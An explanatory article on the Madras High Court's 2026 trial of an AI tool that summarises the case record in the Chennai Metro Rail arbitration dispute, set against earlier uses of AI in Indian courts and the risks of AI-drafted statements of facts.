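# The Madras High Court's first use of an AI tool to sort case documents

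## The court, the metro dispute and its case file

On 28 January 2026 Justice N. Anand Venkatesh of the Madras High Court, in the south Indian city of Chennai, approved a controlled trial of Superlaw Courts, an AI tool that organises, searches and summarises the documents filed in a case. The documents came from a long commercial dispute between Chennai Metro Rail Limited and a joint venture that had built part of its underground line. Counsel for both sides agreed to the trial of the tool. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Madras High Court green lights AI-assisted record analysis*, the tool would help draft an account of the facts and arguments, and the judge alone would decide the case.

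### The court and its delays

India has 25 High Courts, directly below the Supreme Court. The High Court in Chennai, which still uses the city's colonial name, Madras, is the highest court for the state of Tamil Nadu and the small territory of Puducherry. High Courts mostly hear appeals and petitions against the government, but a few, including Madras, also try large civil cases. Under the Commercial Courts Act of 2015, these few courts have a Commercial Division, where a single judge hears business disputes above a set value, including court cases arising from arbitrations. The loser can appeal to two judges in the Commercial Appellate Division. Another company in dispute with Chennai Metro Rail did so after a single judge ruled against it in October 2021. It asked the appeal judges to restore a unanimous arbitration award of May 2021.

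The National Judicial Data Grid, the Indian judiciary's public database, showed more than 50 million pending cases in 2025, over six million of them in the High Courts. Arbitration cases are delayed too, even though the law asks courts to dispose of challenges to awards within a year. In the Madras High Court's *M/S Rs Development And Constructions ... vs M/S Indian Port Rail And Ropeway* (2026), a construction company challenged an April 2022 award, and the court ruled on 4 November 2026. In the same court's *Chief Engineer vs Engineering Products (I) Limited* (2025), Justice Venkatesh decided a petition from 2018. He gave judgment four days after the hearing closed, so nearly all of those seven years passed before the hearing ended. A tool that speeds up reading and drafting would have done little to shorten that wait, unless long files are one reason hearings start late.

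### Arbitration and the record

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Two parties agree, usually in a clause of their contract, that a tribunal of one or three arbitrators will settle any dispute between them. Each side files pleadings (written statements of its claims and defences), then documents and witness statements. The tribunal hears both sides and issues an arbitral award, which binds them much as a court judgment would. In India, the Arbitration and Conciliation Act, 1996 governs arbitration and gives courts a limited role. They can appoint an arbitrator when the parties cannot agree on one, protect money or property while the tribunal works, enforce the award, or annul it.

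Annulment is deliberately hard to get. The losing party cannot appeal just because the tribunal got the facts wrong. It can file a set-aside petition under section 34 of the Act, normally within three months, but it must rely on one of a short list of grounds. Some are procedural, such as a party having no proper chance to present its case or the tribunal deciding something the parties never submitted to it. Others concern the content of the award, which must not conflict with India's public policy. A domestic award can also be annulled for "patent illegality", meaning a serious error that appears on the face of the award. On that ground, judges may not annul an award merely because the tribunal applied the law wrongly, and they may not reweigh the evidence.

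The judge has to check the award against the evidence, because the Supreme Court treats a finding that rests on no evidence, or that ignores vital evidence, as patently illegal. Suppose a contractor complains that the tribunal overlooked a letter. The judge must find the letter, check that the tribunal had it, and see how the tribunal dealt with it in the award. If the tribunal did consider the letter, the judge must stop there, even if he would have given it more weight.

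The court works from the record, meaning all the documents filed in a case: pleadings, evidence, earlier orders and, here, the arbitration papers. Since a 2019 amendment, section 34 has required a party to prove its procedural objections from the tribunal's record. Before that, the party could bring new evidence. If the court accepts a ground, it can annul the award in whole or in part. It can also modify an award in a few limited ways under an April 2025 Supreme Court ruling in a case from Madras.

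A dispute over a different metro line shows how much one document can matter. On 10 April 2024 the Supreme Court annulled an award of US$960 million against Delhi Metro Rail Corporation, citing a "grave miscarriage of justice", according to Linklaters' *Indian Supreme Court annuls arbitral award by exercising extraordinary power*. In the Court's view, the tribunal had overlooked a safety certificate that bore directly on whether the line was fit to run. In July 2026 Ujjal Bhuyan, a Supreme Court judge, said the ruling had done "the most extensive damage to arbitration in India", as reported in LiveLaw's *Supreme Court's 'Delhi Metro' Judgment Caused Extensive Damage To Arbitration In India* (2026). The boundary between checking a tribunal's work and redoing it remains contested, and Justice Venkatesh has to respect it with or without a search tool.

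### The underground contracts

Chennai Metro Rail Limited (CMRL) is a public company owned equally by the central government and the state of Tamil Nadu, according to the Madras High Court's *Chennai Metro Rail Versus Transtonnelstroy Limited* (2025), a ruling on CMRL's challenge to an award in favour of another of its tunnelling contractors. For the first phase of the metro, CMRL divided 18 kilometres of tunnel and 19 underground stations into five packages. In 2011 it gave two of them, UAA-02 and UAA-03, to Gammon-OJSC Mosmetrostroy JV, a joint venture between the Mumbai construction company Gammon India and the Moscow tunnelling firm Mosmetrostroy.

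Business Standard's *CMRL cancels contract with Gammon India* put the two contracts at Rs 932.88 crore and Rs 1,014.42 crore, a total of about 19.5 billion rupees (a crore is ten million). Under them, the joint venture was to design and build seven stations, most of them along Anna Salai, one of the city's main roads, and twin tunnels about 6.4 kilometres long. Gammon took the stations and Mosmetrostroy the tunnels, according to the trade publication Tunnelbuilder.

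The agreement was dated 18 March 2011 and allowed 1,521 days from 2 April, or until about the start of June 2015. The work fell behind, which Gammon blamed on late handover of the site and slow approval of traffic plans and diversion of pipes and cables. Gammon asked for 208 more days, and CMRL refused. It then asked for 419, which would extend the work to 23 July 2016, and CMRL agreed. CMRL turned down another request on 15 October 2014. These dates come from Business Standard's *Chennai Metro rail free to scout for new contractor*, a news agency report of a September 2015 court ruling.

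Mosmetrostroy walked off the site in May 2015. Accounts of the reason differ:

- Sources told Business Standard that the cost of materials had gone up and that the firm had asked for more money.
- Kenyon (2016), in *Contractor walkout sparks Chennai Metro retender*, wrote that it left after failing to agree with CMRL over rising costs.
- The Hindu, in a report built largely on what CMRL officials said, put the departure down to a shortage of cash.

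None of the three includes the firm's own account. Kenyon sent written questions to Mosmetrostroy and CMRL, but neither had replied when the article went to press. The firm left behind all four of its tunnel boring machines, and a vendors' association alleged that it owed about Rs 29 crore. Subcontractors asked the Russian embassy to help recover their money, according to domain-b's *Chennai Metro work halts as Russian JV partner abandons project* (2015).

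The two packages had reached very different stages by then. On UAA-03 only about 300 metres of tunnel remained, and another contractor, Afcons, broke through on the last of it in September 2015. UAA-02 was only about half dug. According to Kenyon, one machine had dug 1,835 metres of the 3,616-metre route and the other 1,700, and the stations were further behind. Floods in December 2015 filled the unfinished tunnels, and the next contractor would have to repair both machines. Any claim about who should pay to finish the line would therefore differ considerably between the two packages.

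CMRL initially held that Gammon had to complete the work with or without its partner. In May 2015, CMRL sources told domain-b that there would be no new tender because the Indian half of the joint venture was still there. By 13 July, CMRL had terminated the contract.

Gammon asked the Madras High Court to stop the termination and to prevent CMRL from collecting on Gammon's bank guarantees. Such a guarantee is a bank's promise to pay the employer on demand if the contractor fails, after which the bank recovers the money from the contractor. On 8 September 2015, Justice K. Ravichandra Baabu allowed CMRL to hire another contractor because the project could not wait, and The Hindu reported the ruling as a relief for the company. But the judge barred CMRL from collecting on the guarantees until a tribunal had decided the main dispute.

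Some of the judge's remarks favoured Gammon. He noted that the extended deadline had not yet passed when CMRL ended the contract, and he saw Gammon's attempt to bring in an Italian company as a sign of good faith. He also rejected an allegation that the attempt was fraudulent, according to Manupatra's *CMRL's invocation of Gammon's guarantee would cause irretrievable injustice*. But he was considering a request for temporary protection, and he did not decide who had broken the contract.

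In January 2016 Kenyon wrote that CMRL had cashed a guarantee of about US$15 million on UAA-03, which the injunction seems to rule out. CMRL may have collected that money before September, or it may have been a separate guarantee.

### From the arbitration to the cases of 2026

Gammon's counsel told the court in September 2015 that the company had already invoked arbitration. The source for this is weak, a news item reposted on a blog (irctcnewsgroup's *Chennai Metro rail fires Gammon, stops tunnelling work* (2015)), but it agrees with the judge's references to a tribunal. Little public information is available about the next several years.

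SupremeToday's *AI Integration in Judicial Processes*, an article on a legal research site, has the fullest list of the cases in the batch before Justice Venkatesh. The article names COVID-19 disruption as one cause of the dispute, which cannot be why CMRL ended a contract in July 2015, and it gives no source for the other causes. The list of case numbers is probably more reliable, since numbers are easier to copy correctly, and Sourav (2026), in *Madras HC Permits Use Of Artificial Intelligence System in Arbitration Proceedings*, separately confirms the first of them, No. 247 of 2022.

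| Matters | Year | Probable nature |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration applications Nos. 291 and 292 | 2021 | Requests for temporary protection; SupremeToday mentions three banks in connection with such relief |
| Arb O.P. (Com. Div.) Nos. 247, 248, 250 and 251 | 2022 | Set-aside petitions |
| A Nos. 2885 and 2887 | 2023 | SupremeToday calls them requests to appoint arbitrators; the "A" prefix may only mean applications made within a larger case |
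| Execution petitions Nos. 54 and 55 | 2024 | Requests to enforce an award |

"Arb O.P. (Com. Div.)" stands for Arbitration Original Petition, Commercial Division. Two facts suggest that the four petitions of 2022 seek to annul awards, though the prefix alone does not prove it. The construction company's petition that the court decided in November 2026 has the same prefix and year, and it was a request under section 34. The draft order in the Gammon matter was also to cover the "findings of the arbitral tribunal", a phrase Sourav quotes from the January order, so a tribunal had already made findings that could be disputed.

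If they are set-aside petitions, the awards were probably made between 2020 and the first half of 2022. The three-month filing limit would normally narrow that range, but the Supreme Court suspended court deadlines for much of the pandemic. On those dates, the arbitrations ended at least four and a half years after the termination, and the challenges took almost four more years to reach a final hearing.

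It is unclear who challenged which award. The case title puts the joint venture first, and Bar and Bench lists its senior counsel, Sivanandaraj, for the petitioners, so the joint venture very likely challenged at least one award. SupremeToday lists CMRL as the petitioner in some of the other matters. Both sides could have challenged the same award, because tribunals in construction cases often allow some claims and reject others, and each side then contests the part it lost. The employer and contractor did this in the railway case that Justice Venkatesh decided in September 2025, though that is not evidence that it happened here.

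The execution petitions of 2024 mean that a party holds an award and is trying to collect on it. They can proceed alongside the challenges because, since 2015, a petition to set aside an award has not automatically halted its enforcement. The losing party has to ask the court for a stay, and the court can require it to deposit money first.

The reports of the January order do not include the amount the tribunals awarded, but the money would matter to Gammon India, which reported a loss of Rs 1,189 crore on turnover of Rs 85 crore for the year to March 2026. Its lenders have classed its loans as non-performing since June 2017, and as part of its talks with them it hired a valuation firm to estimate how much of its arbitration claims it could recover. In its *Submission of the Notice of the 101st Annual General Meeting* (2024), the company told shareholders that collecting on its arbitration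 awards "continues to remain a big challenge". Two governments own the company on the other side, so the public also has a stake in the outcome.

The reports do not give a page count. The Hindu's *Madras High Court to use AI to retrieve information from voluminous documents* (2026) presents the trial as a way to save the court time, and SupremeToday mentions thousands of pages but cites no source. That estimate is plausible for two contracts of this size, with years of letters about sites, traffic plans and extensions, but it is a guess.

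### How software reads such a file

Many documents in an old construction file exist only as scans, which are pictures of pages. According to the passages of the order that Sourav quotes, Superlaw Courts prepares documents with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into searchable text. The tool can then split the text into excerpts, short passages that it indexes one by one. Retrieval means finding the excerpts that best match a question before an answer is written from them.

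Most current tools of this sort use a large language model, an AI system trained on text that writes answers by predicting likely words. Those words are usually right when the model has been given the correct excerpt, but not always. A statement that is false or that the sources don't support is called a hallucination. Even a small error can change the order of events. If a summary of this file dated CMRL's last refusal of extra time to October 2015 instead of October 2014, the refusal would appear to come after the contract was terminated, when it actually came seven months before the Russian partner left.

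## AI in Indian courts before January 2026

Indian courts had used AI for six years before the Madras trial. Most of the tools worked on finished judgments or on speech. A few could read a case file and summarise it for a judge, but the courts either kept these in testing or said little about where they used them.

### Translation and courtroom transcripts

The Supreme Court writes its judgments in English, which many litigants cannot read. On 26 November 2019 it introduced SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), which translates judgments into Indian languages, initially nine, including Hindi and Tamil. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Mobile application to read Supreme Court Judgments* (2019), a record of questions in parliament's upper house, the law minister credited the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's software agency, with a crucial role in building it, and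 also named the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Patna and the technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani as contributors. According to AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, SUVAS runs on Anuvaad, an open-source platform for translating legal documents, and the Supreme Court of Bangladesh has its own copy.

The minister told parliament that the software could translate judgments instantly. The first version covered appeals in 14 categories, including labour, rent, family and criminal cases but not arbitration. Publishing the translations took longer, and the Court released a batch of 1,268 on Republic Day 2023, more than three years after the launch (Supreme Court Observer, *SC Releases 1,268 Translated Judgments on Republic Day 2023*, 2023).

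In September 2023 the Chief Justice asked for about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November, or roughly 480 a day. The Court planned for the High Courts to set up panels of translators that included retired judges, according to a letter circulated by Delhi District Courts (2023). The translation totals that followed therefore reflect human work as well as software.

Those totals do not agree. *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Supreme Court's research centre, states that SUVAS translated about 36,000 judgments into 19 languages in 2023. But India Education Diary's *Supreme Court Adopts AI for Translation and Legal Research* gives 36,271 as the number translated into Hindi, which fits the Chief Justice's request. The white paper probably gives the Hindi figure as the total for all languages.

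Accuracy was a problem from the start because the regional languages had no agreed legal vocabulary, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's justice system. Each translation carries a disclaimer that the Supreme Court is not responsible for mistakes. The disclaimer is tolerable because the judge has already decided the case and the English text still governs. A mistake in a summary that a judge reads before deciding could do more harm.

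Since February 2023, the Supreme Court has also used AI to transcribe oral arguments before its Constitution Benches, the panels of five or more judges that hear major constitutional questions. The tool, TERES, shows the text on courtroom screens as lawyers speak. People check the final version, which the Court later posts on its website.

### SUPACE

SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency, is the earlier project most like the Madras tool. Chief Justice S. A. Bobde launched it on 6 April 2021. BloombergQuint reported that a start-up, ManCorp Innovation Labs, had helped to build it.

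The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes four parts:

- A file viewer turns the case papers, usually PDFs, into text that a judge can search.
- A chatbot answers typed or spoken questions about the case and suggests further ones.
- A "logic gate" pulls out facts under headings such as synopsis, evidence and case law, including a chronology.
- A notebook lets the judge assemble the extracted material into a summary and dictate notes.

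The main design difference is that SUPACE also looks for precedents, while Superlaw Courts, the Madras tool, was meant to use only the case record.

Bobde called SUPACE the first system of its kind in the world and promised that it would not "spill over" into decision-making, according to Greater Kashmir's *AI system to assist judges in legal research*. At first, only judges hearing criminal cases in the Delhi and Bombay High Courts were to use it, as an experiment, OpenGov Asia reported. A month after the launch, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, complained in *Keeping Pace with Supace* (2021) that there was still almost no public information about how it worked.

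In August 2025 the law minister told the Lok Sabha, parliament's lower house, that SUPACE was still experimental and that the Supreme Court might deploy it after buying graphics processors and other specialised chips (Ministry of Law and Justice, *AI in Legal System*, 2025). Six months later, the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government briefing, still listed it as experimental and not in regular judicial use.

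Bhaskar and colleagues, writing between those two dates, described SUPACE in the present tense, as a tool that reduces the time judges spend on routine research and document review. The government's account is more convincing because it came from the Supreme Court's eCommittee, which directs court computerisation, and gives a specific reason for the delay. Nearly five years after a Chief Justice announced SUPACE as a world first, Indian judges still had no case-file assistant from the Supreme Court for routine use.

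### Filing defects and witness testimony

Two later tools had narrower uses. The first checks new filings at the Supreme Court. Registry staff check each petition for missing annexures, incomplete affidavits and wrong formatting, and send defective papers back. The Court worked with IIT Madras to train software on thousands of past filings to spot the same defects. The software flags possible defects early so that lawyers can fix them, but staff still decide whether to accept the petition.

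In March 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, had recently received access to a prototype of the tool. The figure was the same in August, and the tool was still in a pilot in February 2026. Its mistakes are easier to correct than those in a summary, because a lawyer can point to a page that the tool wrongly flags as missing.

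The second tool, Adalat AI, transcribes speech in trial courts. It was developed by a non-profit organisation with research links to Harvard and MIT, and has spread much further than the other tools described here. Judges in Indian trial courts used to write down witness testimony themselves or dictate it to a typist. In February 2025, the Kerala High Court began a pilot of Adalat AI in four courts in the Ernakulam district, including one that hears cases of atrocities and sexual violence against women and children, according to Onmanorama (2025). The High Court then ordered every trial court in the state to record testimony with the tool from 1 November 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*.

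By March 2026 more than 4,000 courts in nine states had Adalat AI, and the organisation was aiming for 7,500 courtrooms by 2027. ThePrint found that some older judges were resistant to it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that some courts credit the tool with shortening cases by 30 to 50 percent, but does not explain how they measured this. The figure seems high for a tool that replaces typing, because waits for hearing dates, lawyers and witnesses also lengthen cases.

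Adalat AI dealt more directly with the substance of a case than SUVAS or the filing checker, because its transcripts of testimony become part of the record and a judge may later rely on a single sentence. The witness, the lawyers and the judge have a good chance of catching a wrong word because they are all in the room when the tool produces the text, an advantage nobody has when a tool processes an older document, such as a letter from 2013.

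### Summaries and research for judges

Bhaskar and colleagues wrote that by November 2025 courts were also using AI Saransh, a tool developed by NIC, to produce short summaries of pleadings so that judges could quickly see what the parties disagreed about. Bhaskar and colleagues did not name the courts that used it or any case in which a judge had relied on a summary.

NIC's Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA) analyses pleadings, judgments and statutes, and produces briefs, summaries arranged by issue and lists of precedents. It draws on more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments. The government presents it strictly as a research aid that does not recommend outcomes.

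The white paper stated in 2025 that LegRAA "is being used". On 31 July 2026, the junior law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the Lok Sabha that LegRAA and Digital Courts 2.1, a case management platform that lets judges dictate orders, were in pilot testing, according to the IANS news agency report *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). Both statements about LegRAA can be true if some judges were using it as part of the pilot, but it had not become a standard tool.

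The budget for AI was also small. The current phase of the government's eCourts programme has Rs 7,210 crore, of which Rs 53.57 crore, about 0.7 percent, is for AI and other new technologies.

Meghwal added that the Supreme Court and each High Court set their own policies on deploying AI. Justice Venkatesh had no national code to apply when he approved the trial in January 2026. The Supreme Court's AI committee did not release its draft national rules, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), for comment until June.

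### Judges and ChatGPT

Some judges used AI without waiting for an official tool. In March 2023 Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, how courts treat bail when attackers have acted with cruelty. He was hearing a bail request from a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. The judge included the answer in his order and refused bail. He wrote that he had consulted the chatbot only to give a broader picture of the law, and that the reference was not an opinion on the merits.

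In January 2025 a judge used ChatGPT in a property dispute to learn the basics of differential GPS, a precise satellite surveying method. The Manipur High Court used ChatGPT to research a question of public employment law. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a news report about the Manipur case and date it to October 2022, which cannot be right because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. If the Manipur case were dated correctly, the bail order would still be the earliest known example.

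The white paper presents these as cautious experiments in background research. That description fits the survey question, where the judge needed to know how a technology works and could confirm the answer in a textbook. Asking about bail law is riskier because the answer concerns the legal test the judge is about to apply.

The Delhi High Court took a firmer line in August 2023, holding that answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot be the basis for deciding factual or legal issues. The shoe company Christian Louboutin had sued The Shoe Boutique over its trademarks and offered a ChatGPT response as evidence of its reputation. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the court reasoned that a chatbot's output depends on how the user words the prompt and that its accuracy is a grey area. The court added that AI "cannot substitute either the human intelligence or the humane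 element" in deciding cases.

Louboutin offered the chatbot's answer as proof of a fact, with no supporting document. A tool limited to the case record is supposed to point to a document already in evidence, which the judge can read while ignoring the tool's wording. The ruling's objection about accuracy is therefore weaker in the Madras trial, provided that somebody reads the document. Its objection about prompts still applies. A lawyer who asks for "CMRL's reasons for refusing more time" may get different excerpts from one who asks for "delays caused by CMRL", and each answer could be accurate but incomplete.

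### The Kerala policy

In July 2025 the Kerala High Court issued what the Oxford institute describes as the first policy of its kind from an Indian state, a set of rules on AI for district judges and their staff. Its main prohibitions are:

- Judges may not use AI as a substitute for decision-making or legal reasoning. They may not use it to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment.
- They may use only tools that the Kerala High Court or the Supreme Court has approved.
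- They should avoid cloud-based services, which include the public version of ChatGPT, unless the tool has that approval.

Even an approved tool may only assist, under strict human supervision. Judges must check its results, including any legal citations, and courts must keep a record of each use. Anyone who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action.

The policy did not bind Justice Venkatesh, who sits in another state and in a higher court. Under it, a district judge in Kerala could not have tried a new tool on a pending case without a higher court's approval. It is less clear whether the judge could then have used the tool to draft the factual part of an order. A statement of facts is not a ruling, but choosing which facts to include can come close to making a finding. In Madras, the judge would have both sides check that choice before he decided anything.

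In the same month, the Bombay Bar Association advised its members to verify every AI output before relying on it. It also recommended getting a client's written consent before putting the client's information into an AI tool, and keeping a record of interactions with the tool. Professional guidance in India therefore already covered consent and record-keeping by the middle of 2025, though as matters between a lawyer and a client.

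### Singapore's small claims tribunals

In September 2025, Singapore's courts introduced a similar AI tool that summarises the documents in small claims cases. The judiciary developed it with Harvey, an American legal AI company, and also uses Harvey's technology to translate documents for the small claims tribunals.

Justice Aidan Xu, who leads the Singapore judiciary's work on technology, explained the project to Indian judges in April 2026. Xu (2026) states in *Technology in the Singapore Judiciary* that lawyers cannot appear in the small claims tribunals. People who represent themselves often file many documents, social media messages and photographs, which neither the other side nor the tribunal can easily follow. The summaries are mainly meant to help each party understand the case against them and prepare a response. They can also help the magistrate, who has to read the same material.

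The summaries are meant to leave out any view of the merits. Singapore allows AI to help judges read and digest material, but as of April 2026 its courts had not used AI to weigh evidence, apply the law to the facts or exercise discretion. A buyer should therefore learn from a summary that the seller has filed a receipt, but not whether the receipt defeats the claim. Xu warned that users must not mistake the output for guidance from the court, and that the tribunals have to manage the risk of hallucination.

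The Madras High Court set the same limit, but the chances of catching a mistake are different. A self-represented buyer may not notice that a summary has left out a message, whereas the two legal teams in the metro dispute know their documents and have every reason to object. However, a small claims file is usually short enough for the magistrate to read in full. The court used the tool in the metro case because the file was so large, which would also make it much harder for the judge to check the summary against every document.

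Singapore also chose common, low-stakes cases, so its courts can compare many summaries with the files. A single construction dispute cannot provide that kind of evidence, even if the trial goes well.

### Was Madras first?

In a passage of the January order quoted by Sourav, Justice Venkatesh called this the first case in which AI assistance was "going to be used by the Court". Bar and Bench took this to mean a first for the Madras High Court, while SupremeToday called it the first instance of "such AI deployment in an Indian court".

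That claim is wrong by years if it means the first use of AI in any Indian court, and doubtful even if it means only the first use of AI to help a judge with a case. The table compares the Madras trial with the most similar earlier uses.

| Use | What the AI worked on | Case publicly identified | Agreement of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPACE experiment, from 2021 | Case files and precedents | None reported | None reported |
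| ChatGPT query on bail, 2023 | A general question of law | Yes, in the judge's order | None reported |
| Supreme Court transcription, from 2023 | Oral arguments | Yes, with published transcripts | None reported |
| AI Saransh, by November 2025 | Pleadings | None reported | None reported |
| Superlaw Courts, January 2026 | The record of one dispute | Yes | Yes, before the trial of the tool |

Judges had also used AI for drafting. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a trial judge in Karnataka who used a generative AI tool to help decide a case. The judge drafted parts of the judgment with the tool, which made up precedents. The Karnataka High Court proposed action against the judge in March 2025.

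The narrower reading holds up better, but it may not hold for the court's registry. By March 2026, the Supreme Court and 16 of the 25 High Courts were using Nyaay AI, a commercial platform for jobs such as checking filings, transcription and translation. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice does not list the 16, but if Madras was among them, its registry may have been using AI before any judge did. "The Court" in the order therefore makes most sense as the judge hearing a case. Nothing in the public record contradicts the claim that no Madras judge had openly used AI in that way before.

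Justice Venkatesh's use of AI could be a national first only in its combination of four features. He named the tool, confined it to one dispute's record, obtained the agreement of both sides, and ordered that anyone could see the interactions through a link. No earlier Indian case with all four has come to light, though the press could easily have missed an order in a less prominent dispute. Justice Chitkara had disclosed a ChatGPT query in 2023, but only in the order refusing bail, when the parties could no longer influence how he used the answer. In Madras, the parties saw the tool demonstrated first and could have objected.

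The headlines put more emphasis on this being a first than the order did. Justice Venkatesh said that, as a precaution, the draft order would contain only the facts, the arguments and the tribunal's findings, because the Court had not used AI this way before.

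## The order of 28 January 2026 and what followed in the case

On 28 January, Justice Venkatesh made one procedural order for the whole batch of petitions, without ruling on any of them. In it, he recorded how the tool worked, set the terms for using it and fixed dates for the final hearing. Almost everything publicly known about the tool's trial comes from that order and the news reports that quote it.

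### The demonstration

When the petitions came up that Wednesday, the judge and counsel watched a demonstration of Superlaw Courts in open court. Bar and Bench reported that they also took part, so they presumably put questions to the tool themselves. The reports do not say who ran the demonstration or whether it used documents from the metro file. The choice of documents matters because a tool that does well on a clean sample contract may do poorly on a faded site letter from 2013.

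The judge also placed on record a detailed note on how the tool works. The reports do not name its author, though the developer seems most likely. According to the note, the tool answers only from the documents filed in the case, and if they do not contain the answer, it reports that it found nothing. It does not offer legal views or assess whether a witness is believable. Its answers are based on passages that a reader can look up.

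The press presented much of this as the judge's own opinion. Sourav, for example, attributes the sentence saying that the system does not draw conclusions to the Court, but SupremeToday quotes it as part of the note, after the words "No legal inference or opinion". The Hindu attributes some of these descriptions to the judge and reports that he "was told" others. Justice Venkatesh probably copied or paraphrased the note in his order. The statements about hallucination and legal inference are therefore best read as the designer's account of what the tool should do. The judge had seen it work for only part of one day and could not confirm that it never adds information missing from the documents.

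His own conclusion was more careful. He recorded that "prima facie", meaning on a first impression that further evidence may change, the parties and the Court were "satisfied with the working method of the algorithm". This covered only the method, and not the results. A demonstration can show that the tool finds a letter when someone asks for it, but to learn how often it misses one, counsel would have to ask about many documents they already knew and count the failures.

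Counsel on both sides agreed to work with the tool and report to the court on its effectiveness within a week. If the week began on the day of the order, it ended on 4 February, eight days before the final hearing. That left the judge some time to drop the tool if their reports were unfavourable.

The published passages do not define effectiveness. One legal team might judge the tool by the hours it saved and the other by the documents it missed, so even honest reports might not be comparable. Bar and Bench calls the exercise a controlled trial, but the controls were limits on how people could use the tool. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone was to prepare a second account of the facts without AI for the court to compare with the first.

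### From the first query to the judgment

The procedure had five steps:

1. Counsel for either side, and the court, put questions to the tool. It replies with excerpts from the record or a summary of them, and a link gives access to these exchanges.
2. Someone uses the tool to help prepare a draft order covering the facts, the pleadings, the evidence, the tribunal's findings and both sides' arguments.
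3. The court circulates the draft to both sides.
4. Counsel check that it records the facts and their own submissions accurately.
5. The judge decides the petitions without AI.

The second step refers to "someone" because the sentence that Sourav quotes doesn't identify who will prepare the draft. The judge wrote only that "a draft order will be prepared". If the judge or his staff write the questions that produce the draft, the court controls what goes into it. An employee of the developer would know the software better, but would be choosing material for a judgment in a case between other people. Opposing counsel could prepare the draft jointly, though they might need longer to agree on a text than the judge would need to write one.

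Accounts also differ on when the use of AI stops. Justice Venkatesh wrote that reliance on it ends "upon such circulation", before counsel check the draft. Bar and Bench puts the end after the check. LatestLaws' *HC agrees to consider an AI Analysed Arbitral Record, Read Text* (2026) adds that the parties would have access to the tool for verifying draft orders, which fits the later end point better. The judge's words are the best evidence, and they also describe the safer arrangement. If the tool missed a letter while helping with the draft, it could easily miss it again when a lawyer used it to check the draft. A lawyer who goes back to the original papers has a better chance of finding the letter.

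The tool works only on documents, but much of an Indian hearing is oral. For the draft to cover what the lawyers said in court, they would have to file written submissions, or someone would have to type up the oral arguments and add them to the file. Either way, nobody could finish the draft before the arguments ended.

The judge set the final hearing to start on 12 February. According to the timetable in SupremeToday, the petitioners had to complete their submissions in petitions 250 and 251 of 2022 by 13 February, and replies would follow on 17 and 18 February. A complete draft order could therefore hardly have existed before 18 February, two weeks after the trial week ended. Counsel's report would have covered the tool's searches and summaries, but not its most sensitive use, drafting the order.

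The published timetable does not mention petitions 247 and 248. Counsel may have argued them already, or the judge may have planned to hear them later.

The reports also don't describe a procedure for resolving disagreements over the draft. Suppose the draft stated that CMRL handed over a station site four months late. CMRL might want it to say that Gammon alleged a four-month delay, and Gammon might reply that the tribunal had found the delay proved. The judge could include both versions as each side's contention. If he chose one, he would be making a small ruling, and he would have to read the award to do that properly.

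### Whether a draft of the facts shapes the decision

Justice Venkatesh kept adjudication for himself, but some lawyers would say it starts earlier than he did. According to SCC Online's *artificial intelligence in trial courts India legal analysis*, a judge's core function is to marshal the facts and appreciate the evidence, after which the judge applies the law and writes reasons. On that description, whoever drafts the statement of facts is doing part of the judge's job.

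This point is especially important in a set-aside petition, because a court can annul an award that ignored vital evidence, and the outcome may depend on how the tribunal treated a single document. If the arbitrators dealt with an important letter in two sentences on page 180 of the award, and the draft order left those sentences out of its account of their findings, a judge relying on the draft could conclude that the tribunal had overlooked the letter. He could then annul a sound award even if every sentence in the draft were true.

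In this case, lawyers for the party defending the award would probably notice the omission, since they would know the page and the omission would hurt their client. Having both sides check is well suited to catching mistakes of this kind, because almost any important omission hurts one of two well-funded opponents.

Emphasis is harder to check than accuracy. A draft might have six pages on the contractor's slow tunnelling and one paragraph on the late handover of the site, with no false statement in either. Counsel had to verify "the accuracy of recording the facts", and such a draft could pass. They could still ask for additions, and a judge with long experience of construction disputes should notice the imbalance. But he would be starting from the draft, and most people find it easier to correct a text than to imagine how they would have written it from scratch.

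Supporters of the trial can reply that judges have always worked from other people's summaries, such as counsel's lists of dates and written submissions, and notes prepared by court staff. A judge knows that counsel's chronology favours the client and reads it with suspicion. An AI-assisted draft has the advantage of having no client, but this may lead a judge to read it less suspiciously than he should. He can ask a clerk why a letter is missing from a note, but a language model asked the same question may give a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how it made the summary.

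Senior judges have since discussed what courts may delegate to AI, though not this case. On 3 September 2026 Justice K. V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court opened an arbitration conference organised by the Gujarat High Court's arbitration centre. *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (Thyagarajan and Joshi, 2026) reports that he accepted that AI can assist judges, arbitrators and lawyers, but warned that they cannot delegate reasoning, judgment or awards to machines.

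Justice Viswanathan illustrated the risk with his first judgment as a Supreme Court judge. It began with the common opening "leave granted", which means that the Court has agreed to hear a full appeal. An AI translation into Hindi rendered this as "chutti swikriti", or "holiday approved", because the software had used the wrong sense of "leave". He caught the mistake because he had written the original. In the metro case, counsel had a similar advantage with their own pleadings, but the judge had not written any of the papers that the tool would summarise.

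His list leaves it unclear whether judges may delegate the statement of facts. A strict reader could say they may not, because the statement is part of the text of a judgment, but it would count as preparation if "judgment" means the act of judging.

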